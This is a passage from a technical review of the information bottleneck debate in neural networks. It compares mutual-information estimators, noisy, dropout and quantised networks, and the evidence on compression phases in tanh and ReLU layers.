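The true mutual information in these networks is infinite or constant, so a better estimator would not find a fall in it. This limits the criticism that Saxe and colleagues estimated mutual information incorrectly, which assumes that a better estimator would come closer to a correct value. The criticism did have some force against their use of a single set of bins for all ReLU layers and epochs. In the 2019 version of their paper, Saxe and colleagues distinguish the assumption of bins or noise, which defines a finite quantity, from the method used to estimate that quantity. For the linear networks, for example, they assumed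 noise and then calculated the information exactly.

In the 2021 thesis, Shwartz-Ziv objected that Saxe and colleagues used the same amount of noise throughout training, although the sizes of activations varied enormously. The thesis also lists studies that found compression with other estimators. One of them, *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, reported a compression phase in a ReLU network trained on MNIST. Its estimate came from a second network trained to reconstruct the images from the hidden layer. The quality of such reconstructions gives a lower bound on the information in the layer, but a lower bound can fall while the true value stays the same.

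Networks that are reversible by design are a harder case for the theory, since they never lose information about the input and still perform well. Shwartz-Ziv hypothesizes in reply that these networks gradually separate the relevant parts of the input from the irrelevant ones, so that the last step can discard the irrelevant parts. If so, the important change in the hidden layers is in how they arrange the information, which I(X;T) doesn't measure.

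### Bins and noise that follow the activations

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) tested the complaint about fixed bins directly in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained networks with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units on the 2017 task. In a ReLU network, they found that the largest activation could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs.

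Besides their percentile bins, which hold equal numbers of distinct activation values, they used a kernel density estimator that adds more noise to layers with larger activations. As described, this adjustment only partly corrects for scale. It multiplies the variance of the noise by the layer's largest activation, so when activations grow 100-fold, the standard deviation of the noise grows only tenfold.

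In one ReLU network, fixed bins and fixed noise showed no compression in the hidden layers, while adaptive noise showed compression in two of them. Chelombiev and colleagues conclude that non-adaptive binning underestimates compression, but the two kinds of method measure different properties. If a layer's activations grow while bunching together relative to their range, the measured information can rise with fixed bins and fall with adaptive bins.

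The ReLU results depended on the initial weights, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average over 50 networks. Tanh networks compressed clearly in the average, as did networks using ELU, Swish or centred softplus, three functions that Chelombiev and colleagues call non-saturating. These three have no upper limit, so compression doesn't require an activation function that is flat at both ends. But they all level off for very negative inputs, so the experiment doesn't rule out that one-sided saturation contributes to compression.

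Centred softplus is ordinary softplus minus ln 2, and ordinary softplus wasn't among the functions they list as compressing. Subtracting a constant from every activation can't change how equal-count bins divide a given set of values. The shift must therefore have had its effect by changing training, so an activation function's shape alone doesn't determine whether a layer compresses.

Weight decay (L2 regularisation), which penalises large weights, made ReLU networks compress strongly. The compression came late in training, as in tanh networks, and stronger penalties moved all the layers towards one point in the information plane. The penalised networks also kept improving on test data instead of overfitting. This fits the view that compression protects against overfitting, but the penalty could equally well have caused the compression and prevented the overfitting separately.

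To compare networks, Chelombiev and colleagues calculated how far each layer's information had fallen from its peak by the end of training. This score was positively correlated with accuracy for the output layer, but not significantly correlated with it for the hidden layers. The output layer uses softmax, which converts its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The layer compresses because these probabilities move towards 0 and 1 as the classifier becomes confident, and so occupy fewer bins. Geiger gives the same explanation for output-layer compression in general.

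### Hashing, replicas and similarity matrices

Other groups used quite different estimators, and several found compression with ReLU. How much each finding shows depends partly on the estimator's assumptions.

**Hashing.** Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018), in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*, set out to resolve the dispute with an estimator called EDGE. It works as follows:

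1. Shift the coordinates by a random amount and divide the space into cells of width ε.
2. Assign each cell at random to one of a limited number of buckets. The number of buckets is proportional to the number of samples, which keeps the computation fast.
3. Do this for the inputs and for the activations, and count how often each pair of buckets occurs together.
4. Compute the mutual information between the buckets from these counts.
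5. Repeat with several values of ε and combine the results, with weights that cancel the largest errors.

Noshad and colleagues proved that the estimate converges quickly to the true value under certain conditions, one of which limits how many times more often X and T occur together than they would if they were independent. A deterministic layer with continuous inputs breaks this condition, because T equals f(X) exactly and the ratio has no upper limit. In their simulations with noisy data, the error shrank more slowly when the noise was lower and the dependence stronger.

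If the dataset is instead the whole set of possible inputs, the ratio has a limit, but the true mutual information is the constant log₂ N for nearly all weights, unless the layer merges inputs exactly. An accurate estimate would therefore stay almost constant during training. The theorem cannot, under either reading, support the claim that the exact information fell.

In experiments Geiger describes, EDGE showed compression on MNIST in tanh and ReLU networks with hidden layers of 1,024, 20 and 20 units. It also showed compression in a ReLU network with layers of 200, 100, 60 and 30 units and in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Nearby activations usually share a cell and therefore a bucket, so activations moving closer together could produce these results. The results are still evidence against the claim that ReLU layers never show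 compression in the information plane.

Marylou Gabrié and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that gives formulas for entropy in very large random systems. It requires wide layers and weight matrices that behave like independent random matrices with no preferred directions. Ordinary training wouldn't preserve that property, so they designed their networks to keep it. They also assumed noise with a variance of 0.00001 to get finite values. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, noted that the estimates agreed well with exact solutions for deep linear networks.

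Geiger describes a study of networks with layers of 1,000, 500, 250 and 100 units, trained on artificial data. When linear layers were combined with ReLU or with hardtanh (a straight line cut off at −1 and 1), the information fell throughout training, sometimes after a brief rise. With hardtanh alone, which saturates completely at both ends, the behaviour was less consistent and depended on the initial weights. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the one-unit model. The compression didn't coincide with improvements in generalisation, and the researchers doubted that the two were linked.

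**Similarity matrices.** Kristoffer Wickstrøm and colleagues used a measure that avoids estimating probabilities. One computes the similarity between every pair of activation vectors, which is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones. The results form an N × N matrix, which one scales so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1. The entropy is then

(1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ λᵢ^α,

which approaches Shannon's formula, applied to the eigenvalues, as α approaches 1. If all the vectors coincide, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If all are far apart, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the entropy is log₂ N. With k equal and well-separated clusters, it is log₂ k. The width of the similarity function decides which distances count as near, much as the bin width does.

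With this measure, networks with layers of 1,000, 20, 20 and 20 units showed fitting followed by compression on MNIST, with both tanh and ReLU. The deeper layers of VGG16 compressed during training on CIFAR-10. A smaller convolutional network compressed only in its softmax layer. Shujian Yu and colleagues had earlier applied a related measure to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and found no compression even though its sigmoid units saturate at both ends. Their rule for choosing the similarity width has drawn criticism because it makes the results depend on the number of units in the layer.

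Adar Elad and colleagues trained a separate neural network to estimate the information in layers of 512 units, after adding noise with a variance of 2. They saw compression on MNIST only when they used weight decay. Geiger attributes this to weight decay keeping the activations small, so that a fixed amount of noise makes more of them hard to tell apart. This can't explain the effect of weight decay that Chelombiev and colleagues measured, because their equal-count bins are unaffected when all activations shrink by the same factor. There, weight decay must have changed the arrangement of the activations, perhaps by making many ReLU units inactive, as Geiger suggests.

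### How much of the saturation account survives

Geiger's 2020 review compares 20 sets of experiments. Six reported compression, five reported none and nine had mixed results. Six studies argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation, and only a few argued for one. A compression phase is therefore less common than the 2017 paper suggested, but the comparison can't establish its cause because the studies differ in their estimators, networks and datasets.

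Measured compression can occur without double saturation. ReLU networks have shown it with estimators based on hashing or similarity matrices, with adaptive bins for some initial weights, and with weight decay. Saxe and colleagues state in their abstract that ReLU doesn't produce a compression phase, but in their discussion they say more carefully that functions like ReLU "do not always compress". The later evidence supports only this weaker claim.

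Saturating at both ends is not sufficient for compression either. The sigmoid network of Yu and colleagues showed none, and Vinayak Abrol and Jared Tanner found none in a tanh network with 200 layers. Saturation produces compression only if enough inputs drive units to a flat end of the activation function and the layer is narrow enough for whole activation vectors to become similar.

The account is much stronger as an explanation of the 2017 plots. Those plots came from networks with narrow tanh layers and small initial weights, measured with fixed-width bins, which are the conditions of the one-unit model. The tanh activations saturated during training, and the compression largely disappeared when Saxe and colleagues changed only the bins. None of the later studies restores the original interpretation, that stochastic gradient descent makes the layers lose information about the input, because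 each one assumes noise, groups the activations or measures similarity to get a value that can fall.

Saturation changes how a layer represents its inputs, so the difference between tanh and ReLU is not merely an artefact of binning activations after the network has computed them. Lorenzen and colleagues also found hidden-layer compression with tanh but not with ReLU in small networks that computed with coarse activations, where they could calculate the information exactly. Geiger regards saturation as one of several ways activations can cluster or shrink, and argues that most of the estimators respond to such geometric changes whatever their cause.

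## Networks with added noise: finite information and clustered activations

Binning and the kernel estimator of Saxe and colleagues blur the activations after the network has computed them. Goldfeld and colleagues instead built the blur into the network. In their noisy networks, every hidden unit adds a small random number to its activation, and the next layer receives the sum. Layer ℓ computes

Tℓ = fℓ(Tℓ₋₁) + Zℓ,

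where fℓ is the usual layer function and the components of Zℓ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The output layer adds no noise. Because the noise is present during training, the weights have to adapt to it.

With noise added, the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer is finite because the input no longer determines the activations exactly. A tanh activation lies between −1 and 1 before the noise is added, so its variance is at most 1. By the Gaussian formula, the unit can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/s²) bits about the input, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. This is 7.6 bits for s = 0.005. ReLU activations have no upper limit, but the information is still finite if their variance is finite.

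Without noise, the mutual information for a finite dataset of N inputs is finite but equals log₂ N for almost all weights. Adding noise lets it fall below log₂ N, because several inputs could have produced the same noisy activation. How far it falls depends on how close together the weights map those inputs.

Noise inside the network also restores the data processing inequality, which can fail for binned values. Noise that an analyst adds only for the measurement doesn't have this effect, a distinction Goldfeld and Polyanskiy emphasise. Suppose X is normal with standard deviation 1, one unit computes 0.1X, and the next multiplies the result by 10. If the analyst adds noise with s = 0.1 to each unit separately, the measured information rises from 0.5 bits at the first unit to 3.3 bits at the second. In a noisy network, the second unit also multiplies the first unit's noise, Z₁, by 10 before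 its own noise, Z₂, is added. The result is X + 10Z₁ + Z₂, which carries just under 0.5 bits.

Results from noisy networks say something about ordinary ones only if the two behave alike. To check this, Goldfeld and colleagues trained convolutional tanh networks on MNIST with different amounts of noise and counted the validation images they misclassified, averaging over eight random initialisations:

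| Noise s | Errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

Networks with little noise also represented the images much as the noiseless network did, but the resemblance weakened as the noise grew. Noise up to about 0.1 therefore makes little difference in this architecture.

### Estimating the information

In a noisy network, I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X), and both terms are finite. Neither has a usable formula, because the noise from earlier layers has passed through several activation functions. The distribution of the layer's own noise is known, however, and the sample-propagation estimator of Goldfeld and colleagues exploits this:

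1. Run the inputs through the network and record the layer's activations just before it adds its own noise.
2. Centre a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation s on each recorded vector, and average the clouds. The entropy of this mixture is the estimate of h(T).
3. Run a single input x through the network many times, with fresh noise each time, and build a mixture from those runs. Its entropy is the estimate of h(T|X = x).
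4. Repeat step 3 for every input, average the results, and subtract the average from the estimate of h(T).

To find the entropy of a mixture, the computer draws random points from it and averages log₂(1/p), where p is the mixture's density at each point. For the first hidden layer, step 3 is unnecessary because once the input is known, only the layer's own noise is uncertain.

For a layer of d units with activations between −1 and 1, Goldfeld and colleagues proved that the average error in bits is at most

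(11.5 c^d + d log₂(1 + 1/s²)) / (4√n),

where n is the number of samples and c is a constant. Halving this bound takes four times as many samples at any width. But each extra unit multiplies the first term by c, so keeping that term's contribution constant takes c² times as many samples.

Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* that every estimator with a guaranteed accuracy needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, and grows faster when the noise is weaker. This is because d-dimensional space has room for exponentially many points far enough apart that the noise rarely makes one look like another. If the activations could be spread over all those points in an unknown way, estimating their entropy would take exponentially many samples.

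For the small 2017 network, the bound required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 1.2 bits. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that more samples didn't change the estimate. The check makes a large error less likely, but the bound doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the published curves.

*Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* extends the noisy-network approach to wider layers by first compressing the data with an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input as a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, this method suggested several fitting and compression phases instead of one of each. The phases seemed to coincide with changes in how fast the training loss fell.

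The method relies on the autoencoder keeping whatever the layer responds to. Suppose the input varies strongly in one direction and weakly in another, and the layer responds only to the weak one. The one-number linear summary with the lowest reconstruction error keeps the strong direction. The estimate is then 0 bits, however much information the layer has about the input. The paper proves that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large.

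### One noisy unit with four inputs

Goldfeld and colleagues used a single tanh unit to show what mutual information measures in a noisy network. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 had the label −1, and the input 3 had the label 1. The noise level was 0.01, and the weight w started at 0. Training kept the unit's constant term near −2.3w, so its activation before noise was about tanh(w(x − 2.3)), which is steepest between the inputs 1 and 3.

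The table shows how the unit changes as w grows. The last two columns give the information for noise of 0.01 and 0.5, with the four inputs equally likely.

| w | Activations for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Bits, s = 0.01 | Bits, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.49, −0.32, −0.13, 0.07 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00, 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

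With a noise of 0.01, the four activations at w = 0.1 are at least 16 standard deviations apart, so the noisy output identifies the input almost perfectly. At w = 1, the activations for −3 and −1 differ by only 0.003, and the noise hides the difference. The output then distinguishes three groups with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, whose entropy is 1.5 bits. At w = 3, the noise also hides the difference between 1 and the other two inputs, leaving groups with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Their entropy is 0.81 bits, the same as the label's, so the output retains only the label. In the training run, the two drops in mutual information came at about epochs 1,000 and 10,000.

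The information is thus close to the entropy of the groups of inputs that can still be told apart despite the noise. Without noise, the exact value would be 2 bits at every nonzero weight.

With a noise of 0.5, the activations move in the same way, but the information never falls. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 are hard to tell apart from the start, so almost no information is lost when their activations merge. The only noticeable effect comes from the two classes moving further apart, which raises the information. The information can therefore fall only if the noise is weak enough to leave inputs of the same class distinguishable before they cluster.

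### The 2017 network with noise

Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the tanh network from the 2017 experiment with a noise level of 0.005. It classified 97% of the test patterns correctly, and the estimated information in its layers rose and later fell. At about epoch 28, the activations in the fifth hidden layer, which has three units, lay along a curve. At about epoch 80 they began to cluster, and the information dropped. It dropped further as saturation pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations.

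A compression phase can therefore occur in the true mutual information between the input and a layer. The 2017 plots still don't measure I(X;T), because the network in that experiment had no noise.

To test whether clustering caused the drop, Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the training with a constraint on the weights. After each gradient step, they replaced the weight matrix W of each layer by

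W − α(WWᵀ − I)W,

where α is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. The correction is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so it pushes the weights towards that arrangement and keeps them from growing large. Most units then stayed out of saturation, no tight clusters formed, and the compression disappeared except for small fluctuations early on. Test accuracy was 98%.

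The unconstrained network's loss on test data began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while its fourth and fifth layers were compressing. The constrained network, which didn't compress, avoided this rise and generalised slightly better. This suggests that good generalisation doesn't require compression, but it doesn't show that compression does harm, because limiting the weights may reduce overfitting for other reasons.

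Clusters can also form without the saturation of tanh units, which is the mechanism in the model of Saxe and colleagues. A linear version of the network, with noise of 0.01 and 89% test accuracy, also compressed, even though its units can't saturate. Its narrowing layers projected the activations into fewer dimensions, where they formed several clusters.

Goldfeld and colleagues also constructed an example with two leaky ReLU units in sequence, each dividing negative sums by 10. Inputs 1 to 4 had one label and inputs 5 to 8 another. Training moved inputs 5 to 8 onto the shallow side of the first unit, which shrank the differences between them, and the information rose at first and then fell. They chose the starting weights to make the effect clear, so the example shows that compression is possible without a flat region, but not that it is common.

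In the 2017 network with ReLU units, the information hardly fell. Many activations gathered at zero, which lowers the information, but others spread out along the positive axis, which raises it. The two effects roughly cancelled. When the noise was large, the tanh network behaved as the one-unit example predicts. Its units saturated and its activations clustered, but the information fell only slightly.

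### What binned entropy measures

Goldfeld and colleagues also computed the binned entropy H(bin(T)) for these noisy networks, using bins ten times as wide as the noise's standard deviation. Its values differed from the estimates of I(X;T), but the two rose and fell together. Both fall when activations cluster, because the activations then occupy fewer bins and are harder to distinguish through the noise.

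In a deterministic network the exact I(X;T) doesn't change, but the activations can still cluster, which lowers the binned entropy. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier plots for deterministic networks had reflected clustering.

Binned entropy measures clustering imperfectly, because fixed bins also respond to the overall scale of the activations, and in wide layers almost every input can have its own combination of bins. The latter happened in the deterministic MNIST network even with two bins per unit, so Goldfeld and colleagues looked at distances between pairs of images instead. Measured in pixels, the distances within a class and between classes overlapped substantially. The two convolutional layers changed this little, but in the two fully connected layers the distributions had separated after one epoch. The classes had formed clusters even though the binned information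 of each whole layer stayed flat.

### Neural collapse and a bound on information

Research on neural collapse offers more direct measures of clustering. In neural collapse, which many classifiers approach late in training, the last hidden layer maps all training examples of a class to nearly the same point, and the class means are equally far from one another. One common measure divides the variance within classes by the squared distance between class means, so a low value indicates tight, well-separated clusters.

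With fixed noise, tight clusters force the information down. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, divide the activation vectors of the last hidden layer by the length of the longest one and then add noise with standard deviation s. Let V be the average squared distance between a rescaled vector, before noise, and the mean of its class. Then

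I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ V / (2s² ln 2),

in bits. The left side is the information about the input that has no bearing on the label. The bound comes from comparing the Gaussian cloud around each input with a single cloud around its class mean. If the two centres are close relative to s, the clouds nearly coincide, and the noisy activation says little about which member of the class produced it. For s = 0.1, the limit is 0.72 bits at V = 0.01 and 0.007 bits at V = 0.0001.

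Sakamoto and Sato also offer an explanation of why compression comes late. They analyse gradient descent with a squared loss and weight decay of strength λ, under assumptions about the network's shape, activation function and initial weights. The time the network needs to fit the training labels doesn't depend on λ, but the time scale on which V becomes small is proportional to 1/λ. With weak weight decay, the clusters can therefore keep tightening long after the network has fitted the data.

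Their experiments on MNIST agreed with this. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 200 units, stronger weight decay made both V and the estimated irrelevant information fall sooner. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so the experiments support the direction of the change but not its size.

This explanation doesn't automatically apply to the 2017 plots, because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained without weight decay. Sakamoto and Sato leave neural collapse without weight decay to future work.

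Good generalisation does not require tight clusters either. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that prevented the classes from collapsing into tight clusters, and these networks generalised as well as those trained without it. In a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic, the clusters began to tighten while the network was only memorising its training examples, well before it could solve new ones.

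### Dropout as a source of noise

Few practical networks add Gaussian noise to every activation, but many use dropout, which multiplies activations by random numbers during training. In the usual binary form, each number is 0 or 1, so dropout switches off a random subset of units.

*Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* proves that binary dropout doesn't make the information finite when the input is continuous. Let B be the pattern of units that are on and off. Knowing the pattern can change the information by only a limited amount:

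I(X;T) ≥ I(X;T|B) − H(B).

A network with m such units has at most 2^m patterns, so H(B) is at most m bits. With independent dropout, there is always some chance that every unit stays on, which makes the network deterministic. Under the conditions of Amjad and Geiger's theorem, its information about the input is then infinite for almost all weights, and remains infinite after subtracting m bits.

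Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation s. For a given input x, the noisy activation then has standard deviation s|f(x)|, where f(x) is the activation before dropout. The uncertainty that remains once the input is known is

h(T|X) = log₂(s√(2πe)) + E[log₂ |f(X)|]

for a single unit. The danger lies near f(x) = 0, where the noise vanishes along with the activation and log₂ |f(x)| goes to −∞. If too many inputs had activations extremely close to zero, the average could be −∞ and the information infinite.

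The average is finite in ordinary cases. For example, it is −1.44 when f(X) = X and X is uniform on [0, 1]. The 2023 paper proved that the information is finite for ReLU networks if the inputs lie in a bounded region and have a bounded density. Activations that are exactly zero do not make the information infinite, because knowing which units are at zero adds only a limited number of bits.

Adilova and colleagues extended the result in 2026 to real-analytic activation functions. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere shrinks near its zeros no faster than some power of the distance to them, so its logarithm goes to −∞ slowly enough for the average to stay finite. By the data processing inequality, every layer after the dropout layer also has finite information, provided that no connection skips the dropout layer.

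The extension covers GELU, which many transformers use, as well as tanh and the sigmoid. An experimenter can insert a Gaussian dropout layer into a model with any of these activations and study finite mutual information without adding noise at every unit. The guarantee doesn't apply to the model as most people run it, because binary dropout is more common than Gaussian dropout, and users normally switch dropout off after training, which makes the network deterministic again.

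The 2023 paper estimated the information in three networks with Gaussian dropout. Two were trained on MNIST, with accuracies of 97% and 99%, and the third was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 94%. In all three, the estimates fell during training while the binned values showed no compression. Either the information fell for a reason other than clustering, or there were too few samples for binning to work in layers of this width. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct, but they raised doubts about whether information and clustering always change together.

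### When information and clustering come apart

Adilova and colleagues examined that question in about 500 models, covering eight architectures and five datasets of images or text. For each model, they computed the ratio of within-class variance to the distance between class means at the end of training.

About half of the experimental set-ups used the conditional entropy bottleneck, a training method in which the network chooses its own noise. For each input, the network computes a mean vector and a noise level and then draws T from the corresponding Gaussian. Training minimises

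I(X;T|Y) + β × (classification loss).

More noise lowers the first term but makes classification harder. Adilova and colleagues varied β from 2 to 1,000, with higher values giving more priority to accurate classification and less to low information. The first term can't be computed exactly, so they trained with an upper bound on it and used the same bound as their estimate.

The other set-ups used Gaussian dropout with a fixed noise level. Adilova and colleagues added a loss term that encouraged or discouraged clustering, and they trained a separate network to estimate I(X;T) from noisy activations. They had too few examples per class to estimate I(X;T|Y) in these models. But the label can account for only a few bits, and the estimates of I(X;T) were so much larger that subtracting the label's share would barely have changed the ranking of the models.

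Models with less information about the input tended to have looser clusters, not tighter ones. The information was negatively correlated with the variance ratio, which is low when clusters are tight. In the bottleneck models, the rank correlation was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data. In the dropout models, it was −0.46 on training data. There were many exceptions. For example, among DenseNet models trained on CIFAR-100 with the bottleneck method, strong clustering occurred with both high and low information.

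A toy model by Adilova and colleagues shows how this can happen. The network places the inputs of a class around a centre in the plane, with standard deviation a in each direction, and then adds noise with standard deviation s. The information about the input beyond the label is

I(X;T|Y) = log₂(1 + a²/s²),

so it depends only on the ratio of a to s. The size of the noisy cluster depends on their sum, since its standard deviation in each direction is √(a² + s²).

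| Spread a | Noise s | Bits beyond the label | Size of the noisy cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

Starting from a = s = 0.3, making the spread ten times smaller removes almost all the extra information and tightens the cluster somewhat. Making the noise ten times larger removes just as much information but enlarges the cluster to a size of 3. The class centres typically lie only a unit or two apart, so at that size the classes overlap heavily. Making both a and s ten times smaller produces the tightest cluster in the table without changing the information.

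This reconciles the negative correlation with the results of Goldfeld and colleagues. They held the noise fixed while training changed the spread, so the information fell as the clusters shrank. In the bottleneck models, a stronger penalty on information leads the network to add noise, which lowers the information and loosens the clusters. Sakamoto and Sato's bound holds in both cases, because a large s makes its right side small whether or not the clusters are tight.

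The toy model fits the dropout experiments less closely, because dropout noise grows with the activations instead of being independent of them. The correlation between information and clustering was also less stable, at −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three groups of dropout models, one trained on CIFAR-100 and two consisting of VGG11 networks with different settings for the clustering term. In the two groups with positive correlations, less information tended to go with tighter clusters.

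Adilova and colleagues hypothesise that generalisation may explain these reversals, since the three groups ranged from underfitting to overfitting. If so, how well a network fits and generalises would influence both its information and its clustering, and neither would have to cause the other. The groups also differ in architecture, dataset or training settings, any of which could have changed the sign.

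## Quantised and binary networks: exact values without added noise

A network can lose information about its input without any noise if its activations take only a few values. In a quantised network, each unit rounds its activation to one of a limited number of levels and passes on the rounded value. A layer of d units with k bits per activation therefore has at most 2^(kd) states, so the exact mutual information between the input and the layer is at most kd bits, even for continuous inputs. Because the network is still deterministic, I(X;T) = H(T), which can be calculated by running every possible input through the network and counting how often each layer state occurs.

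Goldfeld and Polyanskiy attribute the gap between binned and true values to the fact that binning doesn't change the network's own computation. In an earlier example, two inputs gave a tanh unit the activations 0.01 and 0.02, and the binned information rose from 0 bits at that unit to 1 bit at the next, which had a weight of 100. Suppose instead that the first unit rounds each activation to the middle of its bin. It then outputs 0.033 for both inputs, the next unit computes 0.997 for both, and the information is 0 bits at each unit. Later layers can't recover information lost to rounding, so the data processing inequality holds for the rounded values.

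### Precision and quantisation-aware training

Ordinary computer arithmetic already rounds, so, as Lorenzen and colleagues note, one could treat any network as discrete and calculate its mutual information directly. They expected little from this, because 32-bit numbers form such a fine grid that hardly any inputs merge, and the full-precision curves of Saxe and colleagues bear them out. So they made the grid coarser, using quantisation-aware training, a technique that engineers developed to fit networks onto devices such as mobile phones. It works as follows in each layer:

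1. The units compute their weighted sums and apply the activation function as usual.
2. The training program records the smallest and largest activations in the layer over the epoch.
3. It places 2^k evenly spaced levels between them and moves each activation to one of the levels.
4. The next layer receives only the rounded activations.

The backward pass computes the gradients as if there were no rounding. A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the weights would never change if training used it.

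Rounding the activations of a trained network would be equivalent to binning them, and Lorenzen and colleagues expected it to produce the same artefacts. The 4-bit collisions in language models are an example, because von Strauss rounded hidden states that the models had computed at normal precision. By contrast, the injectivity theorem wouldn't cover a model that ran on 4-bit activations, and Nikolaou and colleagues name quantisation as one of the deliberate choices that can create collisions.

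In quantisation-aware training, the quantisation levels follow each layer's range. If all the activations in a layer double, the levels spread out by the same factor and the mutual information stays the same. This largely addresses Shwartz-Ziv's objection to using one set of bins for every layer and epoch. A single unit with very large activations can still widen the spacing between levels for the rest of its layer.

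### Eight-bit networks on the 2017 task

Lorenzen and colleagues trained the 2017 network at 8 bits for 8,000 epochs, with either tanh or ReLU in the hidden layers, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They restarted the rare runs with accuracy below 55%, in which a ReLU layer output zero for every input. The quantised networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

With both activation functions, the output layer gained information about the label and later lost information about the input. The hidden layers behaved differently:

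- With tanh, the last hidden layer compressed, after a fitting phase that a small dip interrupted. The earlier hidden layers stayed almost constant throughout training.
- With ReLU, the information was below 12 bits in every layer, and the hidden layers showed a fitting phase but no compression. In the last hidden layer, the information about the input even rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs.

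The last hidden layer has three units and therefore 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible states, far more than it needs to keep 4,096 patterns distinct. It probably merged some of them because its units saturated. When the levels run from −1 to 1, they are 0.0078 apart, so a tanh unit's activation rounds to exactly 1 once its weighted sum exceeds about 3.1. All patterns beyond that point produce the same value, and later layers cannot use that unit to tell them apart. The same mechanism operates in the one-unit model, but here the network actually loses the information.

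Lorenzen and colleagues also trained 30 networks of each type at 4 bits and at 32 bits to see how much the results depend on precision. The last column describes the tanh networks.

| Bits per activation | States of the three-unit layer | Exact information about the input |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 | Lower overall, with several layers clearly apart |
| 8 | 16.8 million | At or near 12 bits except in the last two layers |
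| 32 | 8 × 10²⁸ | Falls only very slowly from layer to layer |

The 4-bit plots looked much like the originals from 2017. Because the 4-bit networks also fitted the data less well, Lorenzen and colleagues suggest that coarse binning discards information vital to the network. That may be too strong, since they report that accuracy suffered only slightly at 4 bits. A tanh network can evidently learn this task fairly well with 16 levels per unit, so most of the information that coarse binning discards can't have been essential.

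Lorenzen and colleagues also trained 8-bit networks for 1,000 epochs on shuffled labels, which have no connection with the inputs, while measuring I(T;Y), the information about the true labels plotted on the vertical axis of the information plane. In the layers whose curves they could tell apart, information about the input rose. Information about the true labels rose too, most noticeably in the hidden layers of the ReLU network, although the training did not reward this. When a layer separates more patterns, it automatically has more information about any function of those patterns, including labels the network has never encountered. A rise in I(T;Y) is therefore weak evidence that a hidden layer is learning the task.

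### The 2017 result reconsidered

Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the original results were not artefacts of binning, because the last hidden layer of the quantised tanh network compressed even though nobody binned its activations afterwards. The network's information plane also closely resembled that of an ordinary tanh network measured with 256 bins. The researchers agree with the critics about ReLU, because the hidden layers of the quantised ReLU network didn't compress on the same task.

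They anticipate the objection that they have only moved the discretisation from the measurement into the network. They reply that this makes a fundamental difference, because any information loss they measure now happens in the network's own computation.

That answer is right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Lorenzen and colleagues draw. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a network at ordinary precision, and its exact information stays at 12 bits in most layers. Exact values from a quantised network can't show that the 2017 curves measured I(X;T) in the original one. The exact values also show compression in only one hidden layer, while the 2017 plots showed it in all of them. The experiment does establish that compression can be a real loss of information in a deterministic tanh network whose activations are coarse enough. Lorenzen and colleagues say they had hoped to resolve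 the controversy but could not, because the result depended on the architecture.

### Handwritten digits

For MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues built an 8-bit ReLU network that narrows through layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units before its ten outputs. They trained it 20 times for 3,000 epochs, and its accuracy reached about 90%. The last three hidden layers showed a clear fitting phase, and small compression phases appeared in the ReLU layers at around epoch 1,500. So ReLU layers can also compress when mutual information is computed exactly, at least when they are this narrow. The two-unit layer has 65,536 possible states and MNIST has 70,000 images, so the layer can't give every image its own state.

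Lorenzen and colleagues then tried other architectures. When the narrowest layer had four units, the curves kept their shape but moved to higher values. With four layers of ten units, or with a small convolutional network, the curves for the hidden layers were almost constant at the maximum. Both of these networks reached accuracies of about 95% or more, so the information planes showed almost no change for the architectures that performed better. They therefore call the information bottleneck a limited tool for analysing deep learning when it is computed exactly.

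Binned estimates of mutual information can rise when a network widens again after a narrow layer, an error that exact values avoid. The quantised "hourglass" network, for example, narrows to two units and then widens to four and eight. Its last three hidden layers had almost identical curves, because the wider layers could not regain the information lost at the two-unit layer and could lose little more.

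### The first binary networks

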